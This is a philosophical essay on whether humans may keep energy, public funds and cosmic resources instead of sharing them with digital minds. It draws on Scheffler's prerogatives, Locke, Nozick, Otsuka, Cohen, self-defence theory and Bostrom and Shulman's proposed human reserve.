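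Arguments that appeal to distance in time are even less useful against digital contemporaries. Mogensen, in *'The only ethical argument for positive δ'?*, examines the idea that people are permitted to care less about later generations because kinship weakens over time. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, objects that people are at least as closely related to their own descendants as to unrelated strangers alive today, to whom they owe a good deal. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that closeness in time itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. If he is right, a digital mind existing today has, other things being equal, a stronger claim to rescue than a human who will be born in a thousand years.

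Riedener's own reason for caring less about the distant future might apply to some digital minds. He thinks people's lives become inauthentic if they act for things whose value they can't appreciate, and life in a million years may be too strange for us to appreciate. A digital mind whose greatest pleasure had no human equivalent could be just as strange. But people could ask it what it enjoyed and perhaps come to understand, which they can't do with someone who doesn't yet exist.

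We also don't know how much of people's confidence about saving comes from a belief in a permission, since they may think that later generations will be rich enough without their help. We can separate these explanations by imagining later people who would be poor. Suppose a generation drains an underground lake to fill swimming pools, although its grandchildren will die unless it leaves them half the water. Few people would defend this. But if the grandchildren would have plenty of water anyway and only wanted bigger pools, most would see nothing wrong with using the lake.

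Digital minds that need energy to survive are more like the thirsty grandchildren than the rich ones. Humans can't justify keeping that energy by pointing out that most people reject Ramsey's saving rates. Humans have a much better case if they need the energy to stay alive, just as the older generation would if it had to drink the whole lake to survive.

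## Where keeping resources turns into taking or harming

A generation that drains a shared lake to fill its swimming pools is taking water that also belongs to others, not just declining to give away its own. Scheffler's formula doesn't distinguish between the two, because it counts other people's losses in the same way whether someone fails to help them, robs them or kills them.

Kagan objected in 1984 that a multiplier M high enough to let people keep $10,000 rather than save a stranger's life would also let a man kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Lowering M enough to forbid the murder would also oblige everyone to give up the $10,000 to save the stranger.

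The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* distinguishes the complaint that consequentialism demands too much from the complaint that it permits too much, because it allows someone to kill an innocent person if this saves two others. A prerogative answers only the first complaint. On its own, it strengthens the second, since people could then harm others for their own benefit as well as for the general good. A town could use a prerogative to justify raiding the digital minds' power station as easily as keeping its own electricity.

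### Scheffler's reply

Scheffler's reply to Kagan, "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", denies that the two choices usually involve the same personal loss. Someone who pays to save a stranger gives up money she already has. The man who spares his uncle goes without money he never had, and he also avoids horror, self-loathing and the risk of prison. For most people, sparing the uncle is no real loss, so there is nothing for M to multiply. Similarly, preventing deaths by starvation in distant countries takes far more of a person's resources than not sending poisoned food there.

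A killer without scruples would feel no horror. Scheffler replies that a lack of qualms does not prove that the murder is good for the killer, who may still lose a great deal by it. This reply offers digital minds little protection, because an administrator could delete thousands of them with one command, feel nothing and break no law.

Scheffler also considers what would happen if everyone did the same. A world where people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one where they kept their money while strangers needed it. This is true whatever the killers feel, and equally true of a world where people routinely deleted digital minds. But no single killing has all the consequences of routine killing, and the prerogative applies to one act at a time. Scheffler suggests one could apply it to general rules instead, although he admits the argument would need more detail.

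His other proposal is to change the prerogative itself. On the "no-harm" version, a person may favour her own interests only if she does not harm others in pursuit of an outcome that is less than the best. He believes the arguments for this ban on harming would also support bans on theft and lying. One possible reason for the ban, he says, is that bans on harming are easier to teach, learn and obey than duties to prevent harm, and fit people's natural ideas about what they are responsible for. He finds this argument forceful but claims only to have shown that such a reason could exist.

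With this change, the prerogative can justify not giving energy to digital minds, but not taking energy from them. It can therefore justify humanity in keeping the resources only if keeping them counts as not giving rather than taking.

The no-harm version also fails to protect humans from having their resources taken, because it forbids harm only when a better outcome was available. Suppose an engineer cuts off the energy that sustains a town of 1,000 people for a month and uses it to run 120,000 digital minds for the same month. If nothing else he could do would produce more welfare, Scheffler's theory permits him to take the energy, even though the residents had no duty to give it away.

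Forbidding what the engineer does requires a restriction, a moral ban on certain acts, such as killing, even when they would produce the best outcome. Scheffler finds restrictions puzzling because they forbid one killing even when it would prevent several others, but most people accept them. If a restriction protects the town from the engineer, though, it also forbids the town to do the same to digital minds.

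### Declining to give away what people own

The permission is most secure when a person keeps her own property. Suppose a woman owns solar panels and declines to connect them to a data centre full of digital minds. On the deontological views that Shulman and Bostrom mention, she may keep her electricity, and a neighbour may not take it to power the minds.

She may even be free to stop a gift she has already begun. If she has powered a digital mind for free for a year and then unplugs the cable, the mind stops running, but many people would compare this to no longer paying a stranger's rent. If the mind owned the panels and she unplugged the same cable, she would be killing it. The physical act is the same in both cases, so whether she harms the mind or only stops helping it depends on who has a right to the electricity.

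This makes ownership very important. If humans owned all the energy on Earth, letting digital minds die for lack of power would count as failing to give, however many died. Anyone who uses the distinction between killing and letting die to defend humanity's permission to keep the energy must therefore also defend humanity's claim to it.

People's bodies belong to them more securely than energy does, because nobody is as closely connected to a coal seam or a hydroelectric dam as to their own body. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* discusses David Sobel's example of Sally, who will die unless Joe gives her a kidney. Sally might complain that letting Joe refuse demands too much of her. The natural reply is that Joe takes nothing from her, but that reply appeals to his right to his own body rather than to the size of his loss.

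People's claim to their wealth is also doubtful if digital minds produced it. Bostrom and Shulman think that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. They add that consent does not always protect digital minds enough, since engineers might design a mind to agree, or an unusually compliant mind might copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited class. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 digital minds work as accountants without asking them, earns $50 million from their work and pays them nothing. If they ask for $5 million worth of electricity, the firm can't treat the request as an appeal for charity, because it owes them wages.

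Existing property law may not protect humans for long either. Shulman and Bostrom note that, under democratic principles, a large majority of digital voters would control the system of property rights. Humans could object if the majority left them with nothing, but they would need an argument about what a majority may do to a minority. Pointing out that the old law had assigned the energy to humans would not be enough.

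### Claiming what nobody owns

Bostrom and Shulman expect access to unclaimed resources to become much more important as populations of robots and digital minds grow. Most of the Solar System's resources lie beyond Earth, where existing territorial and property arrangements don't provide a stable framework. They want to supplement the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over these resources. Humans might be tempted to claim every asteroid, and all the sunlight that misses the Earth, before any digital minds exist to object.

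A prerogative gives little support to a human claim on resources that no one yet owns. If humans held back, they would lose only the chance to acquire something they have never had. A claim also imposes new duties on others. When a farmer fences off common land, everyone else acquires a duty to stay out. Being free to put one's own interests first does not obviously include the power to impose such duties. If digital minds later began mining an asteroid that humans had claimed, and humans drove them away, the humans would be defending their property only if their original claim was valid.

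The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that people could come to own unowned things by working on them, provided they left "enough, and as good" for others. These others must include people who arrive later. Otherwise one generation could divide up all the land and leave its children with nowhere they had a right to be. Digital minds would also arrive later, so excluding them would be arbitrary.

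People disagree about how much the first claimants must leave for others. Nozick took Locke's condition to require that a claim not leave others worse off than if the thing had remained unowned. Humans could often meet this requirement. For example, a digital mind that buys electricity from a human-owned solar farm may be better off than if nobody had built the farm. But Nozick denied that someone could claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he liked. Claiming all the sunlight in space could be similar if digital minds had no other source of power.

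The philosopher Michael Otsuka set a stricter condition in his 2003 book *Libertarianism without Inequality*. Claimants must leave enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share, and he measures advantage by opportunity for welfare. This can favour humans. If a human needs 120 times as much energy as a digital mind for an equally good month of life, the human's equally advantageous share is 120 times as large. With eight billion of each, humans could claim 120/121 of the energy, or about 99%.

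But humans' share falls as the digital population grows. Once there are 960 billion digital minds, humans could claim only half. A rule that made each mind provide for its copies out of its own share would prevent this. Similarly, having ten children doesn't give a farmer a right to her neighbour's fields.

### Excluding digital minds from public support

Governments already hold large resources on behalf of their residents, so refusing to share these with digital minds is different from refusing to give away private property. Shulman and Bostrom's example of a universal basic income shows how serious the conflict could be. Suppose a government pays 10 million humans from a fixed budget of $24 billion a month, and then admits digital minds on equal terms. A human needs $1,200 a month to survive and a digital mind needs $10, the same 120-to-1 ratio as in the energy example.

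| Number of digital minds | Equal monthly payment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,400 | Humans receive twice what they need |
| 10 million | $1,200 | Humans receive just enough |
| 110 million | $200 | Humans receive a sixth of what they need, and digital minds 20 times what they need |
| 2.39 billion | $10 | Digital minds receive just enough |

If the digital population doubles every month, equal payments fall below what humans need the month after it reaches 10 million. Spending the money wherever it buys the most life would be even worse for humans, because digital minds would receive it first.

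The government could instead pay everyone according to need. The budget would then support all 10 million humans and 1.2 billion digital minds, with half the money going to each group. This is far better for humans than equal payments, but a digital population that starts at 10 million would exceed 1.2 billion after seven doublings.

Faced with these figures, a government might make the payments only to humans. Leaving aside the comparison with racism, the problem is that digital minds could be claiming the payments as a matter of justice rather than beneficence. People asked to give up something of their own out of beneficence can object that they would lose too much. That objection doesn't answer a claim of justice, which concerns whether the thing was theirs in the first place. If two flatmates jointly win $1,000 and one keeps it all, she can't excuse herself by saying that $500 is a large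 sacrifice, because that $500 was never hers.

The same point applies to the formula if C measures what humans would lose from their fair share. C is then zero for returning anything above that share, and zero times M is zero, so even an enormous multiplier would not let humans keep the excess.

Whether the basic income belongs partly to digital minds depends on where the money comes from and who is a member of the society. If humans fund it as charity, digital minds have only a claim of beneficence. But if the government funds it by taxing the output of digital workers, it would be strange to call those workers' share a gift from humans. Digital minds who live under a country's laws and contribute to its economy would have much the same claim as any other resident.

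G. A. Cohen thought that even in a just society, everyone has a personal prerogative to pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent. Thrasher and Hankins (2013) connect this prerogative with his idea that individuals must have space to live their own lives. But Cohen also criticised the common argument that inequality is just if talented people need high pay as an incentive to do work that benefits the poor. He objected that they often need the incentive only because they refuse to do the work for less.

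The concession creates a problem for Cohen, because a surgeon might use her prerogative to demand high pay. *The Permissibility of Prerogative Grounded Incentives in Liberal Egalitarianism* (Thomas 2005) examines whether a fully just egalitarian society could allow incentive payments on this basis. Even if it could, the prerogative would cover only what individuals do with their own time and talents. It might let a human surgeon refuse to spend her weekends treating uploaded patients' old biological bodies, but it would not entitle her to vote those patients out of the public health service.

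Otsuka argues in *Prerogatives to Depart from Equality* (2006) that the case for favouring oneself and one's family within a just society is weaker than it seems. He is concerned with equality of opportunity, which two people have, roughly, if they face the same choices and would end up equally well off by making the same ones. He discusses David Estlund's example of Paul, who wants to help Pauline give up accountancy and make clothes for a living. Otsuka points out that this help would depart from equality only if it raised Pauline's opportunity for welfare above the average, not if it brought her up to the average from below.

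Cohen distinguished between workers who want extra pay simply because they can get it and workers who need it to compensate for unusually burdensome work. By this reasoning, humans might not need a prerogative to receive more money than digital minds, since a biological body is also a burden that requires food, sleep and a warm room. If an extra $1,190 a month only gives a human the same opportunity for welfare as a digital mind, it restores equality. Humans would need a prerogative only if they wanted more than this.

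Otsuka assumes that equality leaves everyone able to lead a decent life, and rapid copying of digital minds could make this false. In a footnote, he says he believes that people should draw lots when there isn't enough for everyone to survive, and that someone who grabs what she or her family needs acts wrongly, although we might excuse her. If humanity seized all the energy it needed to survive in such circumstances, it would at most have an excuse, and an official who was in no danger herself might not have one.

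A lottery could also be very unfavourable to humans. Suppose there is enough energy to keep either one woman or 120 digital minds alive for a month. If each of the 121 gets one ticket, and a digital mind that wins shares the energy with the other 119, the woman has less than a 1% chance of getting it. A coin toss between her and the whole group would give her a 50% chance. Defenders of equal chances would have to decide whether each individual or each side should get an equal chance.

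Limiting reproduction would avoid many of these choices. Bostrom and Shulman think any universal safety net will soon need such limits once minds can reproduce cheaply. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that someone who copies herself might have to share her vote with the copies. These rules would restrict a freedom most humans value but would not deprive any existing mind of support.

The rules would be harder to apply to minds that someone had created illegally. A criminal might make a million copies of a digital mind and disappear. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of such copies, which would discourage people from making them. Letting the copies die would be much harder to justify, since they broke no law. Few people would let a child starve because her parents had ignored a limit on family size.

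### Shutting down digital minds to free resources

A government that cannot support everyone may consider shutting down some digital minds. If those minds have a right to the energy they use, shutting them down is killing for gain, and neither a no-harm prerogative nor an ordinary restriction on killing would allow it. The only serious argument for doing so is that humans need the energy to survive.

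It is sometimes permissible to kill to save lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two common justifications. An attacker who is trying to commit murder may be liable to the force needed to stop him, meaning that he has no right against it. Killing may also be permissible as the lesser evil, as when a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and it kills one workman instead. The good achieved must then be much greater than the harm. The workman keeps his right not to be killed, so many people think that he or his family should receive compensation.

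Neither justification applies to shutting down peaceful digital minds. The minds are not attacking anyone, and shutting down 120 of them to keep one human alive is not the lesser evil if each mind's life is worth as much as the human's. The engineer who takes energy from the town could more plausibly claim to be choosing the lesser evil, since he saves 120 minds for each human who loses a month's energy.

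Quong argues in *The Morality of Defensive Force*, against the dominant view, that self-defence can sometimes be justified by an agent-relative prerogative to give greater weight to one's own life and interests. Unlike Scheffler's no-harm prerogative, Quong's can permit harm, so it is the closest thing in the literature to the permission humanity would need to shut digital minds down.

Quong's prerogative applies most naturally to threats from innocent people. Nozick imagined a man trapped at the bottom of a well when the wind blows someone down it. If he does nothing, she will survive but crush him. He can save himself only by vaporising her with a ray gun. Many people think he may fire, even though she has done nothing wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought he may because she would violate his right not to be killed, even without acting. Critics reply that a falling stone would then violate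 his right too. Quong's prerogative avoids this objection because it appeals to the special importance the man's life has for him.

Otsuka thinks the man is not allowed to fire. The falling woman is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander would be, and he may not kill a bystander to save himself. If Otsuka is right, even a digital mind that innocently endangers humans keeps its right not to be killed.

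But a mind that runs on its own electricity is more like a man who, through no fault of his own, is blocking the only way out of a burning building than a man falling on someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people, including Thomson, think nobody may kill him to escape. Shutting the mind down for its energy seems even worse because, like killing a fellow castaway for his water, it would take something the victim was entitled to use.

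Suppose a fault in the grid causes a digital mind to start draining a hospital's emergency batteries, and the mind cannot stop. This would be a closer parallel to the well. A patient on a ventilator might be able to invoke Quong's prerogative to justify disconnecting the mind. An engineer who is in no danger would need another justification, such as the hospital's right to the batteries.

Quong holds that anyone who defends herself must also accept moderate burdens to avoid killing. If someone attacks a woman at a party and she can safely leave, she may not stay and kill him. Critics object that this blames the victim for standing her ground when the attacker could stop at any time. An innocent digital mind has a stronger claim than an attacker to be spared in this way, so the patient should not shut it down if she can easily move to another ward.

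People may also be able to pause a mind instead of killing it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers permanently store the state of the most advanced AI systems when terminating them, so that others could revive them later. They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the cost of running a system on this, which is about $10 for a mind that cost $10,000 to run. If people restart the mind when the shortage ends, the shutdown resembles a long anaesthetic. If they never intend to restart it, the shutdown is much closer to a killing, even though they have stored its state.

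People might also try to protect themselves indirectly. Suppose a power surge is about to destroy a hospital's equipment and kill its patients. Engineers could divert the surge to a data centre, where it would kill digital minds, or they could disconnect the hospital, knowing that the surge would then reach the data centre. Some views forbid people to harm innocents in self-defence but allow them to "duck" a harm that will then hit someone else. Marshall argues in *Bringing About Equality* that, on such views, the choice between these methods doesn't affect what is permissible. If so, the engineers can't justify the minds' deaths just by disconnecting the hospital instead of diverting the surge. This doesn't settle whether both methods are permissible or neither is.

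### Creating minds and then refusing to support them

Creators of digital minds have less freedom than strangers to refuse them resources. Bostrom and Shulman hold that both society in general and an AI's creators have an obligation to consider its welfare if it matters morally. They count as creators both the original developer and whoever brings a particular copy into existence. If creating a dependent mind is like making it a promise, Scheffler's prerogative would not normally excuse its creator for refusing to support it.

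Suppose a company creates a digital mind, runs it for a year and then wants to shut it down because it is unprofitable. The company may own the electricity, but a mother also owns the food in her kitchen, and that doesn't permit her to let her child starve. The company might argue that a good year is better for the mind than no life at all, but nobody would accept that argument from a mother who abandoned her one-year-old.

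This obligation probably has limits. Most people expect parents to make large sacrifices for their children, but not to give up their lives for a child's minor benefit. Creators might similarly keep a prerogative with a much lower multiplier. They can't raise the multiplier again by creating more minds than they can support, because they could have created fewer.

A company might also create a mind by accident while trying to build a useful tool. Jeff McMahan discusses a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car. He thinks a pedestrian in its path is permitted to kill her in self-defence, because she knowingly took a small risk with other people's lives and it is fairer for her to be harmed than the pedestrian. He would not say this of someone whose telephone sets off a bomb that a terrorist has secretly connected to it, since that person had no reason to expect danger.

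A company that knows its training methods might produce a mind is more like the driver. Many philosophers doubt that the driver's slight responsibility could make her liable to be killed. But paying a mind's electricity bill is a much smaller burden than dying, so slight responsibility may be enough to justify making the company pay.

This doesn't imply that humanity as a whole has lost its permission. A farmer who has never used a digital mind's services did not create one. The company's owners and investors have the clearest duty, and customers who paid for the minds' creation may share it. If the company goes bankrupt, its minds are like orphans, and a government that licensed the company and taxed its profits would have a stronger duty to support them than one that had tried to ban it.

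Most digital minds might also owe their existence to other digital minds. If one mind and all its copies each make one copy per round, there are more than a million minds after 20 rounds. Each mind that chose to make a copy would have the first duty to provide for it, and could not pass this duty on to humans. But if the company had given the original an irresistible urge to multiply, the company would be responsible for the copies as well, just as someone who releases a pair of rabbits on an island is responsible for their thousands of descendants.

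People born long after the first digital minds would not have created them, but they might still inherit duties along with wealth. A daughter who takes over her mother's company takes over its debts, and if she goes on profiting from minds that her mother created, she can hardly refuse to support them because she did not create them herself.

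## How large a share the permission could protect

Even if humans own their resources fairly and have met every duty to the digital minds they created, they might still hold far more than the permission lets them keep. A woman may refuse to die for strangers, but that permission doesn't let her keep a second house whose price would save thousands of them. Nozick imagined a monster that swallows everybody, but people can also share resources with digital minds instead of giving up everything.

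### Three ways to divide the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies.

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three ways to divide resources: all to humans (A), all to digital minds that get far more welfare from them (B), or 99.99% to those digital minds and 0.01% to humans (C). It estimates that C is about 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian, and perhaps more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective. The first estimate holds if digital minds get the same welfare from every unit of resources. The second relies on the enormous wealth digital minds would create, because 0.01% of it could be far more than everything humans own today.

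The second estimate also depends on how quickly extra wealth stops benefiting people. Let c be a person's consumption as a multiple of the amount at which life is barely worth living. If the parameter η from the savings model is 2, the person's welfare is proportional to 1 − 1/c. If policy A would give everyone 100,000 times the minimum, policy C would give everyone ten times the minimum, and so 90% of the most welfare they could have. C would do even better if the total were larger. But if η is 1, welfare grows with the logarithm of c, and C provides 90% of the welfare that A would only when A would give everyone 10⁴⁰ times the minimum.

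Some people's returns might not diminish. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. For her, C is only 0.01% as good as A. Others might want more galaxies because their rivals have some. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of the income their wealth could earn, so even they don't seem to feel they have enough. This is weak evidence about welfare, though, since people can keep money that does them little good.

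The 90% estimate is therefore most plausible for biological humans with ordinary wishes. If humanity includes uploaded people, who can use more energy to live faster or make copies of themselves, its returns from extra resources may diminish no faster than those of other digital minds.

### What a fixed percentage takes from digital minds

Policy C sounds like a tiny sacrifice for digital minds because it takes only 0.01% from them. The multiplier M, however, compares amounts of welfare. Let V be the welfare that digital minds could produce with all the resources, s the share that humans keep, and h(s) what that share is worth to humans. If digital welfare rises in proportion to resources, the digital minds lose s × V, and humans may keep the share only if

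s × V ≤ M × h(s).

Suppose V is a trillion times h(s). Under policy C, s is 0.0001, so digital minds lose 100 million times what humans gain, and M must be at least 100 million for the permission to cover the policy. With the figures used earlier, judgements about the drowning child and the $10,000 donation put M between 100 and 10,000. Policy C therefore fails the test by a factor of at least 10,000, even though a total utilitarian would consider it almost perfect.

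Bostrom and Shulman suggest other minimum levels, which they consider plausible but progressively harder to defend. The most modest is a fantastically good life for everyone. They also suggest a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person, or 0.0008% for eight billion people, and a share such as 10% for humanity as a whole. The table assumes that V is a trillion times what each reserve is worth to humans.

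| Reserve for humans | Share of the total | Smallest M that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| A quadrillionth for each person | 0.0008% | 8 million |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 100 million |
| A tenth for humanity | 10% | 100 billion |

The trillion figure is only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable estimate of V. As *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, different theories of welfare can imply different values for the same future. If digital minds had strong desires but hardly any conscious experiences, someone who identifies welfare with pleasure might put V close to zero, while someone who identifies it with satisfied desires might think it enormous.

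V may also exceed what digital minds would actually gain. Some experts Caviola and Saad surveyed saw technical obstacles to building super-beneficiaries soon, and little commercial motive to build them. If companies used the energy to run bookkeeping software with little capacity for joy, the software would gain much less than V. But this excuses people for keeping the energy only if they can't give it to minds that would benefit a great deal.

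### Diminishing returns and a subsistence minimum

Scheffler's rule requires humans to compare their reserve with every better option, including a smaller reserve. Suppose V is a billion units and M is 200. A share of 0.01% is worth 1,000 units to humans, and a share of 0.001% is worth 900. The larger share takes 100,000 units from digital minds, which is less than 200 × 1,000, so humans may keep it if the only alternative is to keep nothing. But moving to the smaller share would give digital minds another 90,000 units and take only 100 from humans. Because 90,000 is more than 200 × 100, humans have to move to the smaller share.

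The same comparison applies to each further cut. As the reserve shrinks, each cut takes something more important from people, and eventually M times their loss is as large as the digital minds' gain. The faster human returns diminish, the smaller the reserve will usually be when this happens.

As the share shrinks, at some point a further cut would kill people. A subsistence minimum stops the share from shrinking to nothing only if M is high enough to protect that minimum. In the energy example, people may keep what they need to survive only if M is at least 120. If M is 200, the reserve stops shrinking at that level, but if M is 100, people have to give up even what they need to survive.

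A larger universe does not make this minimum harder to defend. If humans discovered that they could reach a thousand times as many resources, V would be a thousand times larger, but the share of energy they needed to survive, s, would be a thousandth as large, so s × V would stay the same. If they instead insisted on 0.01% of everything, digital minds would lose a thousand times as much as before. A fixed amount of energy is therefore easier to defend than a fixed percentage.

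*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes reserving the Earth or the Solar System for humans forever, and says there could be a septillion (10²⁴) star systems within reach. Suppose digital minds could get 120 times as much welfare from the Solar System as humans would. Humans may then keep it if M is at least 120. Keeping 0.01% of all those star systems would mean keeping 10²⁰ of them, and nearly all of these would add little to the lives of people who already had the Sun.

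Even the Solar System is much more than people on Earth need. About one two-billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, and digital minds could use most of the rest without making the planet darker or colder. Humans should therefore find it much easier to justify reserving the Earth than the whole Solar System.

The M required also depends on the standard of living being protected. According to a comment on the essay, regular rocket trips to Mars could take millions of times the energy needed to keep a person alive. Suppose such trips used a million times a woman's subsistence energy and made her life twice as good. Each month, digital minds would forgo 120 million months of life for an improvement worth one month to her. She would be permitted to keep flying only if M were at least 120 million, whereas an M of 120 would permit her to keep the energy she needs to live.

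### A fixed human standard under a cap

With a cap on what anyone can be required to lose, the amount people may keep doesn't depend on how much good digital minds could do with it. Suppose the cap guarantees each person a way of life that takes 10 units of energy. Eight billion people may then keep 80 billion units. That is 0.1% of a total supply of 80 trillion units and 0.0001% of a supply of 80 quadrillion, but each person lives just as well in either case.

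A cap on people's losses requires a baseline to measure them against. People might lose nothing under policy C compared with their lives today, since it could make them much richer. But they might have a tenth less welfare than under policy A, and if that were the baseline, a strict cap would let them refuse policy C. Today is the more reasonable baseline, since people can't lose resources they have never owned.

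When energy is scarce, a cap can be very harsh on digital minds. If the total supply were only 80 billion units, humans could keep all of it and every digital mind would stop running. The reserve would also grow with the human population. If the population doubled every 50 years, the reserve would have to be more than a thousand times as large after 500 years. *Sanctuary for Humans* limits its refuge to people alive now. Guaranteeing the same amount to all their descendants would probably require limits on human reproduction, just as digital minds might have to limit copying.

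### Reasons for a reserve that need no prerogative

Shulman and Bostrom defend policy C without relying on a prerogative. They recommend making it more likely, and the two extreme policies less likely, to hedge against moral error and respond to moral pluralism. They say game theory and political realism also favour it.

The hedge works best if each moral view has similar influence. Suppose a woman thinks total utilitarianism and a human-centred view are equally likely to be right. She scores each policy from 0 to 100 under each view and averages the two scores.

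| Policy | Utilitarian score | Human-centred score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 0 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 99.99 | 90 | 95 |

Policy C wins easily, and it would still win if she thought utilitarianism had a 10% or a 99.9% chance of being right.

But she could also compare raw amounts of welfare. If V is a trillion times what the reserve is worth to humans, policy C loses 100 million times as much digital welfare as it saves in human welfare, so even a 1% chance that utilitarianism is right would favour B. Shulman and Bostrom notice a similar split in how to handle uncertainty about the value of creating super-beneficiaries. One approach would have people spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if this was probably a mistake. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that people should set something aside for existing humans even if this is probably not the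 best use of resources.

Pluralism concerns disagreement between people who may each be certain of their own view. Forethought imagines that most people want a familiar kind of good life, while a smaller group wants as much welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Bostrom and Shulman explain that such a division would suit utilitarians well because they don't mind where or when welfare occurs. They can wait for distant galaxies and leave nearby resources to people who care about their own homes and children.

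Groups that care nothing for each other's views can reach the same division by bargaining. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals with different values may both expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one side takes everything. On the scores in the table, a group with a 50% chance of winning can expect 50 points from such a fight. Policy C would give humans 90 and utilitarians 99.99, so humans would prefer it unless they were more than 90% certain of winning, and utilitarians unless they were more than 99.99% certain.

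These reasons apply no matter whose resources are at stake. A digital mind that was unsure about utilitarianism would have the same reason to leave something for humans, even though it would lose nothing by giving them less. The same reasons count against policy A, so humans can't use them to justify keeping everything. And once the two sides have agreed on a division, a digital mind that took the human reserve would break an agreement as well as cause harm.

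Bargaining protects people only while they have something to bargain with. If digital minds became certain of winning a conflict, they would have no selfish reason to offer humans even a 0.01% share. Shulman and Bostrom warn that weighting interests by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to those who want to help the vulnerable. People would keep a prerogative even if they became weak, though it would not stop others from ignoring it.

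Shulman and Bostrom therefore think the hardest problem is making a compromise last. They suggest creating a large majority of flourishing digital minds who want to preserve it. They also propose "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties who distrust each other could build or inspect together and then trust to enforce an agreement.

Making digital minds that will agree to a human reserve may seem manipulative, just as many people would object if parents engineered their children's genes to make them obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers may have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default. They add that a well-designed mind might support the reserve without the guilt or inner conflict that an engineered child might suffer. This reply is stronger when the minds are asked to tolerate a small reserve that deprives them of little than when they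 are asked to give up their lives for it.

A reserve for humans would come with limits on how people could use it. The compromise that Shulman and Bostrom favour includes measures to prevent extreme misery, even if they leave humans somewhat worse off. Under such limits, someone could heat a swimming pool with their share of the energy but could not use it to run a million digital minds in agony.

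### Whether replacing humanity would be best at all

Humans need a prerogative to keep their resources only if giving them up would do more good. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, denies that it would be best to give everything to digital minds. Hong supposes that the resources that sustain one happy human could instead sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times her welfare. Replacing her with them would raise both total and average welfare, and so would replacing every other human in turn. Giving extra weight to the worse off would still favour replacement, because every new mind would be better off than the human it replaced.

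Hong's solution is to apply diminishing returns to the welfare of whole groups. The more welfare a group already has, the less another unit adds to the value of the world. Suppose humans receive x% of the resources and super-beneficiaries receive y%. Human welfare is then x and digital welfare is 1,000y. If we take the square root of each group's welfare and add the results, the value of the world is

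√x + √(1,000y).

This is highest when y is 1,000 times x, so humans should receive 1/1,001 of the resources, or about 0.1%. If super-beneficiaries were 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the best human share would be 0.01%, the same as in policy C. This match doesn't independently support policy C, because Hong chose the square root for its simplicity and the efficiency figure is an assumption.

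Other functions give very different results. With a fourth root and the original 1,000-to-1 ratio, humans should receive about 9%. With a logarithm, they should receive half, however efficient digital minds are. This is because log(1,000y) equals log 1,000 + log y, and the first term doesn't depend on how people divide the resources.

If Hong is right, humanity doesn't need permission to do less than the best to keep this share, because keeping it is best. But it would also be wrong for humans to give it away, since Hong assumes that people ought to do whatever has the best consequences. And if humans wanted 1% when the best share was 0.1%, they would still need a prerogative to keep the other 0.9%.

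The theory also protects humanity better than it protects individual humans. Suppose super-beneficiaries already exist and there is only enough energy to keep eight billion people alive. A human share of 0.1% would keep eight million people alive and leave the rest to die. Under the theory, this would be better than keeping all eight billion alive.

Much depends on how we divide beings into groups. If everyone belongs to one group, the theory favours super-beneficiaries as strongly as utilitarianism does. If each individual is a separate group, the theory becomes the familiar view that gives priority to the worse off, which also favours replacing humans. Hong suggests that differences matter when they help explain large gaps in welfare, as the difference between humans and super-beneficiaries does. Other differences may count too. If humans lived among many digital minds with human levels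 of welfare, Hong thinks they might deserve schools and planets of their own, much as a linguistic minority may deserve schools that teach in its language.

Digital minds could also form many groups, since their designs may differ widely. If there were 999 kinds of digital mind and each counted as a group, humans would get a thousandth of the resources under the logarithm instead of half.

Counting groups separately creates another problem. Suppose a society with 1,000 units of welfare starts to mistreat its bald members slightly, which makes them a separate group, and each group then has about 500 units. The society's value would rise from √1,000, or about 32, to √500 + √500, or about 45. It would be absurd if oppression improved the world. Hong therefore proposes that we can't compare worlds that contain different groups.

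Under this principle, Hong can still say that replacing humanity would be worse than coexisting with super-beneficiaries. Humans already exist, so both futures contain the same two groups, even if one dies out. But the principle also strangely implies that creating a new group through oppression would not make the world worse, and that creating super-beneficiaries alongside humans would not make it better, even if they were blissfully happy and nobody lost anything.

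Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) gives a different reason not to fill the universe with super-beneficiaries. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill starts from what he calls the monoculture problem, which is that nearly all existing theories rank endless copies of one ideal life above a variety of lives. Forethought notes that this includes egalitarian theories, because identical lives are perfectly equal.

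MacAskill proposes instead that similar lives add less and less value as their number grows. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares this to lighting up a map, where the first lives of a certain kind brighten their region a lot and later ones barely brighten it further. If human lives light up a region that no digital mind reaches, replacing the last humans with another trillion copies of a blissful program would presumably make the world worse.

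This might not protect the people alive today. A few million humans might cover the human region almost as well as eight billion, and emulations of human brains might do so with much less energy. The view also implies that another deeply happy life would add almost no value if enough similar lives already existed, which is hard to accept when we think of the person living it.

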